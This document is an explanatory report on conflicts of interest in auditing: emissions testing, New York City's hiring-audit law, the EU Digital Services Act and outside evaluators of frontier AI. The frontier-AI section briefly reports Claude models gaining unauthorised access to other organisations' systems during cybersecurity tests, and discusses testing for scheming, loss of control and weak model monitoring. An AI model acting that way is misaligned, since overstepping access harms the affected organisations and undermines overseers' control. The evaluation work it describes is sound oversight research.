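Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested, usually at a private garage. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete by passing more cars but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010.

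Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the garage the following year. The test fee is small, but the garage may also lose servicing and repair work, on which the owner of a car such as a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee might spend over $2,000 a year. Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars fail, so Bennett and colleagues equate a rise of 0.07 points with passing one in every hundred cars that should fail.

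Busy areas might have cleaner cars, so the researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. They also looked at 442 sites that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and utility companies. These sites had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Newly opened garages were more lenient than established ones when they had competitors nearby.

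New York also provides a real figure to compare with the invented 2% chance of exposure. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, covering every testing site at least once. These checks, together with consumer complaints, led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, which together equal about 1.5% of the sites in the study. AI auditors in Britain have no licence to lose and no regulator making yearly visits, so their chance of exposure may well be lower.

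### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

The main counterargument is that auditors sell credibility. A firm that signs misleading reports may lose every client once people find out, so it should give up one client to protect the others. This is the loss if exposed in the calculation above, and for a large firm it could be far more than £5 million. At a 2% chance of exposure, softening a report would lose the firm money on average if the possible loss were more than £8.1 million. At a 0.2% chance, the possible loss would have to be more than £81 million. Few of the small specialist firms that audit AI have that much to lose.

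Some evidence suggests that markets punish misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that companies that misbehave later do worse against their rivals, but that the effect is significant only where they face competitive pressure. Companies under that pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. This seems to contradict the New York results, where competition made garages more lenient. The likely explanation is that competition helps when the customers who choose a company dislike its misconduct, whereas drivers gain from an improper pass and the people who breathe the fumes do not choose the garage.

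Under the client-pays model, job applicants can be harmed by a lenient audit but don't choose the auditor, like people who breathe polluted air. Employers could help them by refusing reports from auditors they don't trust. The software company would then have a commercial reason to pick a strict auditor, and a strict report might even improve the auditor's chance of being rehired. This works only if employers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, which is difficult when both use the phrase "independently assured".

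Reputation also works better when failures are public. Brundage and colleagues attribute commercial aviation's safety record partly to the industry's interest in safety, since few people would fly if planes often crashed. Even so, Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. Of the Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management. AI failures are often much harder to see than plane crashes. For example, an applicant whom software wrongly rejects usually gets the same email as other rejected applicants.

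A large firm's reputation may matter little to the person who handles the client. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed after an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had an enormous amount to lose as a firm, but according to Brundage and colleagues, its internal incentives favoured keeping clients happy. Andersen also had consulting income to protect, since Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. AI assurance providers could face the same conflict, because many offer to fix the problems they find.

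### What carries over to AI

None of these four studies covered AI auditors, but the direction of the effect probably carries over. Assessors gave more favourable results when the party they were judging paid them or could easily go elsewhere, and both conditions are common in AI auditing. In New York, new garages were the most willing to be lenient, which is a particular concern for a market as young as AI auditing. The Gujarat results also suggest that qualifications and rotation rules do little unless somebody rechecks the work, which matters for any plan to borrow professional rules from accountancy.

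The size of the effect in other industries can't be used to predict its size in AI audits. It ranged from roughly one extra pass in every hundred failing cars to 29% of pollution readings being falsely reported as compliant. AI audits may also be harder to recheck. In Gujarat, a second team could take another sample from the same chimney. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates earlier results, and that outsiders have limited ways to tell when this has happened. If the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model, a second team could repeat many tests fairly cheaply.

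An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant could look for another, but only a few companies build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues write that outside evaluators of these models depend on the companies' goodwill. Even a non-profit that accepts no fee could lose its access after a harsh report, and that risk can affect its choices much as the risk of losing future fees would.

These studies also mostly measured false reports rather than omitted harms. Gujarat's regulations fixed the list of pollutants, New York fixed the vehicle test, and a bond rating addresses only the risk of default. Short and colleagues counted only violations that auditors interpret the same way in every country, which excluded the right to organise. Their finding about returning auditors is the closest evidence on omission. They expected these auditors to concentrate on problems they had checked before, which would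 narrow an audit without any dishonesty. The results fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. In a voluntary AI audit, the client helps to write the list of harms. The calculation for the hiring software suggests that financial pressure would affect that list more than it would affect the findings, but these studies do not estimate by how much.

### When could a private market of AI auditors work?

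Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, used a game theory model, with no data on real auditors, to work out when private auditors could keep AI companies safe. In the model, a government requires every AI company to use an auditor, and auditors decide whether to invest in the tools and staff needed to detect unsafe behaviour. Good auditors make this investment, and its cost leaves them with one unit less profit than poor ones. Companies see which kind of auditor they have, then decide whether to take safety precautions that would slow them down in a race to market. The government wants good auditors but cannot tell the two kinds apart.

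A flat payment to every auditor does not help, because poor auditors receive it too and remain more profitable. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. Companies with a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing for its investment. It stops investing, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back when the government discovers that an auditor missed an unsafe company. Good auditors keep their payment because their clients behave. The payment has to satisfy a simple condition:

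*payment* is greater than *profit gap ÷ (1 − q²)*

Here *q* is the chance that a poor auditor detects an unsafe company. It is squared because companies compete in pairs, and an auditor whose two companies are both unsafe keeps its payment only by catching both. The payment has to exceed the profit gap of one unit if poor auditors never detect anything, and 1.33 units if they detect unsafe behaviour half the time, because they will then sometimes keep the money.

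The scheme collapses if a fifth of the payment is turned into bounties. It also works less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a problem for frontier AI because few companies develop it. If the payment is too high, auditors hold companies back even when the risks are low. The government must also monitor AI companies itself, or it will never learn what the auditors missed.

Bova and colleagues did not model AI companies that reward auditors for approving their systems, and they acknowledge that such rewards could outweigh any government payment. In the hiring software example, softening the finding about women gains the auditor £62,000. If the government paid the auditor a sum that it would reclaim on exposure, and the chance of exposure stayed at 2%, that sum would have to exceed £3.1 million to outweigh the gain. If the government instead rechecked a fifth of all audits, as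 the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and always spotted a softened finding, the expected cost of exposure would rise from £100,000 to at least £1 million. That is far more than the £162,000 in future fees at stake, even with no government payment.

In this model, however, the government sets the targets that auditors test for, and it would presumably reclaim a payment only when an auditor missed one of them. If those targets left out applicants with unusual careers, an auditor could ignore those applicants, pass every recheck and keep the full payment.

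## What do audits cover when the law requires them but the audited company buys them?

A government can specify by law which harms an audit must check, instead of leaving that choice to the client. New York City tried this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law specifies what the auditor must calculate, but the employer that uses the software still chooses and pays the auditor.

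### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. As Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain, a tool meets this test only if the employer does one of three things:

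- relies on the tool's output and nothing else
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule other factors, including a human decision.

Suppose two New York employers buy the same CV-scoring program. The first gives the score 60% of the weight when choosing whom to interview, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30%, a written test 30% and a manager's opinion 40%, so it does not. A low score could keep the same applicant from getting an interview at either company. Soon after the final rules came out, the lawyers Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) noted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the definition appears to permit this difference.

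An employer with a covered tool must have had it audited within the past year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The software vendor has no duties, because the city can regulate employers in New York but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may still commission an audit and pass it to customers, but each employer remains responsible for complying.

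The auditor must be independent. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, this rules out anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, who works for an employer that wants to use it, or who has a significant financial interest in its use. The list does not include the fee for the audit itself.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one:

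*impact ratio* = *selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 90 of 360 women. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83. The ratio for men is 1 because they are the group with the highest selection rate.

The audit summary must report these figures, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The usual benchmark is 0.8, from the federal four-fifths rule that the pymetrics auditors applied. A lower ratio can attract attention from federal regulators or lawsuits under other laws, though it does not prove illegal discrimination.

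Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.43, which the law does not require anyone to calculate.

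### What the calculation leaves out

The required figures cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability, age or religion. They also don't measure whether high scorers do the job better. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, but that software could still have selected men and women of every race at equal rates.

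Audits can also leave out very small groups. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exclusion has a statistical basis, since small samples give unreliable ratios, but in practice it mostly removes Indigenous applicants.

The required audit covers the hiring tool but not the rest of the hiring process. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a whole process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but women's impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.79 in middle-salary jobs and 0.77 among those aged 46 to 55. People over 55 made up 15.6%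 of the city's labour force but did not appear in the process. An audit limited to the figures New York requires would have missed both the salary and the age results.

Galdón-Clavell runs Eticas, a firm that sells audits, and so gains from the argument that audits should be broader. The Barcelona audit's funder restricted it to bias and fairness, so it did not measure the privacy and governance risks that Galdón-Clavell had also flagged.

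New York's rules also allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows what pooling can hide. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics, the company with the computer games, scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across those employers, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every racial group studied passed the 0.8 benchmark.

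The researchers then calculated the ratios for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to these positions. The large gaps did not show in the pooled figure because positions with small gaps offset them.

These results predate the law and come from many countries, so they do not show how often New York's audits have this problem. Most applicants also did not state their race. But Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not distinguish between pooled and position-level ratios, and that its worked example appears to use pooled data from several employers. pymetrics had no power to edit or block the study.

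### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes searching for each employer's documents. The 391 employers were drawn at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

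These numbers look like mass disobedience, but the study cannot establish that. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer does not use a hiring tool of this kind.
- It uses one but does not know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it.
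- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are legal, and nobody can tell which from a website. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. Even Galdón-Clavell describes the result as 5% of "covered employers", although nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covered.

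An employer may also have a financial reason to buy an audit and withhold it. If the maximum fine applies once a day, withholding the report costs at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad ratio could give a federal regulator or rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost much more. Several audit providers told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, but its reasons are unknown.

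This could explain why the published results looked so good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short of that benchmark. Employers may be withholding bad results, although the researchers could not test this. Their sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and they collected it only a few months after the law took effect.

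### What the published audits contain

A year later, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reported on a larger study. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Only 31 organisations had posted them, and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring.

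Eleven auditors wrote the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of them, and BABL AI produced 16%. HireVue hired DCI after the dispute over its 2020 audit. Several employers that use HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appear to have posted results from the same DCI analysis. The pooling rule may allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

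Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. That share is much higher than the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, at least partly because one audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had the earlier study's 2.3% chance of being low, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

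The data behind the ratios were often weak. About 16% of reports used test data, which the rules permit when an employer has too few real applicants. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another report used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so these audits don't measure how the tool treats real people.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculation leaves them out. Suppose the tool that selected 120 of 400 men and 90 of 360 women had also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If all 100 were women and the tool had rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 90 out of 460, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.65. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.38.

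Gerchick and colleagues ran this check wherever an audit gave the number of people with missing data, and found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the reported ratios. That is a worst case, because the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

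Employers, vendors and auditors did not always mention these weaknesses. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

### What the auditors say

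*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people involved in the audits, conducted between July and December 2023, and on 46 public comments on the draft rules. Vendors and other companies had lobbied for a narrow definition of the tools. Civil society groups wanted to remove the phrase "substantially assist", which they feared would let employers exempt themselves, but the phrase stayed. Some of the researchers belong to groups that had commented on the draft.

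Auditors said they had trouble getting data. The employer must commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them or cite a nondisclosure agreement. One auditor said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that was roughly the national figure. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, although the rules forbid it.

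Many interviewees audited companies that were already their clients. Some also sold advice on data management or on preparing for other laws, and two said this paid better than the audits. Auditors disagreed about whether advising a client made them less independent. Some employers did early audits in-house, reasoning that a different department counted as independent.

The interviewees mostly supported the law's aims. Several said it had persuaded clients to document their systems and discuss bias for the first time, and one compared it to a first pancake, which usually comes out badly but makes the next one better. These accounts don't show that applicants benefited. One participant said that candidates' needs differ from those of the company buying the service, and that it was not the participant's job to meet both.

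### Who checks the checks

New York has done little of the rechecking that the researchers arranged in Gujarat. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP.

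Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found almost no breaches. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data auditors used and how employers posted results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

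DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, including better reviews of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so checking them could reveal poor audits but not employers that had failed to publish a required one.

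Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division, and is paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would help with missing and careless audits, but it would not require audits to cover age or disability.

### How the EU's Digital Services Act differs

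The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. The companies choose the auditor, so this is also a client-pays arrangement, but the law leaves them fewer decisions.

| Decision | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The employer or the vendor | The platform |
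| Who decides whether the law applies? | In practice, the employer | The European Commission, based on user numbers |
| What must the auditor examine? | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Whether the platform meets its duties under the Act |
| Must the auditor give a verdict? | No | Yes: positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| What follows a bad result? | No duty to change the tool | The platform must say within a month what it will change, or justify not doing so |
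| Where do the results go? | A summary on the employer's website | To regulators, with a public version |

Auditors check whether platforms meet a broad set of duties, including explaining how their recommendation systems work, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and assessing and reducing risks to children, elections, public health and basic rights. The Act requires platforms to give auditors access to relevant data and premises. An auditor cannot take a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold that platform related non-audit services in the previous year.

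The client still has some influence over scope. The Act lists types of risk, but the platform first assesses how they arise on its service, and the auditor then judges that assessment. If the platform overlooks a specific danger to teenagers, the auditor may overlook it too.

### A floor that can become a ceiling

Specifying the calculation in law seems to limit what a paying client can hide. An employer cannot ask the auditor to leave out the figures for Black women unless they make up less than 2% of the data. Over half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio the client would probably have preferred not to publish.

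But the employer still makes most of the decisions around the calculation. It judges whether the law applies, it or its vendor supplies the data, and the employer can withhold the report at little risk. An honest auditor can't help if nobody commissions an audit. If the city had decided which tools were covered and kept its own register of audits, it could at least have known which audits were missing.

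Published audits also seem to cover only what the law requires. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported results only for the groups that the law names. Employers have little reason to ask for more, since testing for age bias, for example, costs extra, doesn't count toward compliance, and could produce evidence for a lawsuit. Auditors have also built their services around the required tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas developed to streamline compliance. Auditors do offer broader advice, but they mostly sell it separately to the client, so applicants never see it.

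HireVue's history fits this pattern. Its voluntary audit in 2020 raised concerns about accents and disability, neither of which the New York calculation covers. One vendor is not enough to show that the law made audits narrower, and many employers that published a report might have bought no audit without the law. Nobody measured what New York employers were buying before 2023, so it is hard to tell how much the law narrowed existing audits and how much it led to new ones.

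A broader legal scope such as Europe's would avoid part of this problem, but it would again give auditors who want to be rehired more room to be generous. Two auditors given the same data should calculate the same impact ratio, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a platform has done enough to protect children.

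## What do outside testers of the most capable AI models get to check?

New York's lawmakers chose the calculation for hiring audits, and employers then had to find auditors to do it. Developers of frontier models invited outsiders to test their models before any law required it. Some of the best-known evaluators refuse payment from the companies they test, so they have no fees to lose, unlike the pollution auditors under Gujarat's old system. But the developer still controls what they can see and often has some control over what they publish.

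### Who funds the evaluators?

An evaluator of frontier models may depend on several kinds of support:

| Support | Usual source | What the evaluator loses if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for an evaluation | The developer or another client | Income |
| Free model use or computing credits | The developer | Cheap testing |
| Non-public information | The developer | Evidence that nobody else can supply |
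| Grants and donations | Foundations, individuals, governments | Money for salaries |

Suppose an evaluator runs a model five times on each of 200 tasks, and each attempt uses 3 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the test costs $30,000. If the developer stopped providing free tokens, a donor could pay that bill, but could not buy the developer's internal records or interviews with its staff.

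METR, a non-profit, gets most of its income from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant number of free tokens from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

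That last rule is stricter than METR's earlier one. In an older forum post, METR's Elizabeth Barnes was open to such donations if they made up less than half of METR's funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. She listed them, along with free model access, as incentives that might conflict with METR's independence. Refusing the companies' money also makes it harder for METR to compete with them for researchers.

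Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, is less strict about donors but publishes its funding figures. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies it might evaluate, gave 32% and 6% of its 2025 revenue, all as unrestricted donations. The companies gave nothing, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. Staff with a significant financial interest in a developer cannot evaluate its systems.

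Philanthropic funding can be concentrated too. Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress and runs capability benchmarks. According to its *Funders* page, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has given it at least $34.6 million since March 2025. Of this, $22.7 million came in October 2026 for general support, which lets Epoch AI choose its own subjects. Other grants were for particular projects, such as a public tracker of data centres.

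Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has a conflict-of-interest policy. It supports modelling the evaluation sector on larger, well-established industries in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). One such industry is accountancy, where firms accept fees from clients.

Commercial firms sell evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen is one of many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients.

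### Why does an unpaid evaluator still need the developer?

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. METR meets these conditions more easily than most evaluators, but it cannot do this work without Anthropic's permission.

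Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks and whom the banks cannot remove. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because the group has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. Curi raises METR's investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's systems. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of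 OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. People in the field also argue that it has always been small, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models.

These ties are a reason for caution, but METR's access has already been useful. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts METR had asked for, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

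Some assessors avoid relying on access. Buck, a LessWrong user who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood's existence. But an assessor without access has to decide how to treat missing information. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, once gave Google a poor security score because Google disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. If the assessor makes its best guess instead, a company with unusually poor security gets a better rating by disclosing nothing.

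### Which risks do they test?

METR has mostly measured what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) can do, from small code edits to AI research. More recently, it has studied whether agents might take actions that nobody intended, and whether a developer could detect and stop them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing to pursue a goal. RAND, a policy research institute, has focused on deliberate misuse. Government institutes do much of the testing for cyberattacks.

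These groups give other risks less attention. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover four categories: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. METR, Apollo Research and RAND work mainly on the first two, so their main work doesn't cover a teenager's dependence on a chatbot or the theft of users' data. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Axios that many evaluations also fail to measure how often models introduce security flaws into software or how much their answers vary.

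Funders' priorities explain part of this pattern. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced funding for METR to test whether models can act as autonomous agents and for RAND to work on misuse. A group testing for chatbot addiction would have needed another funder. But the funder did not impose the subject on METR, whose mission is to provide early warning of catastrophic mistakes with AI. The European AI Office, a public body, also pays METR to work on loss of control, so philanthropists are not the only funders with this focus.

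Developers also have some influence over what gets tested. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for severe harms, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and a developer has an obvious reason to invite outsiders to test against a threshold it already uses. The most likely explanation for the focus on severe harms is that donors worried about catastrophe support organisations whose founders share that worry, and developers give those organisations access to study it. This is an inference, and testing it would take something like the bond-rating study, in which the payer changed while the work stayed the same.

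### What did METR find in Anthropic's risk reports?

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, including one that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR a fuller one.

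METR had already reviewed one section of the previous edition, in which Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, that the model could not automate research in key fields. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of planned corrections to the report.

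The October review covered misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They began before the new access arrangement, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

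METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

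METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more information, including the private report and extensive other internal data. The stated terms let Anthropic redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

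| Review | What METR used | Risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The report, some non-public material and later evidence | Very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Low | Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk |
| November 2026 | The internal report and extensive internal data | Low | The models may have crossed a warning threshold |

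A company could truthfully announce that an outside evaluator had agreed with it three times and leave out the evaluator's reservations, much as HireVue's press release left out the limits of ORCAA's audit.

The November review also shows how a redaction can hide important detail. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated that one private indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

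Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra says AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so investigators need to produce new evidence. Publishing it would let rival companies copy good practice and let other scientists judge whether an evaluator was competent or too friendly. On the general question of publication, Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Both concerns are reasonable. METR's right to say when a redaction matters partly addresses them, because it warns readers that something important is missing, though they still cannot check the missing material.

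### What do developers want from outside testers?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers, says outside assessors can check a developer's work, apply their own methods to the same question, or supply expertise the developer lacks. It wants them to complement internal teams, not replace them. It leaves developers to decide when to use them and how deep the assessments should go, based on what is most likely to produce useful results.

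The Forum gives practical reasons. Few organisations can do this work well, and their results are hard to compare without shared technical standards. Repeating a full set of tests takes time and computing power and may expose trade secrets. Reviewing a test's design helps most early on, when the developer can still change it, and only the developer knows when that is.

This argument better supports letting developers choose the timing of an assessment than its depth. The Forum itself reports that repeating a developer's tests often uncovers subtle mistakes, such as scoring errors or results that change with slight rewording. It also accepts that documents describe how safeguards should work and may not show how they perform in practice. METR's October review had this limitation because it relied on Anthropic's written account. Assessors are less likely to find a safeguard that fails in use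 when a developer gives them only documents.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how far readers should trust a frontier audit. Several of them, including Brundage, work at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Others work at METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence if companies adopted the proposal.

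| Level | What the auditor can establish | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public access and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
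| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Unlike the accountants' reasonable and limited assurance, the AI assurance levels also depend on scope. An auditor needs a wider view of the company to reach the higher levels, which would stop a company from earning a high rating by having one harmless claim checked thoroughly.

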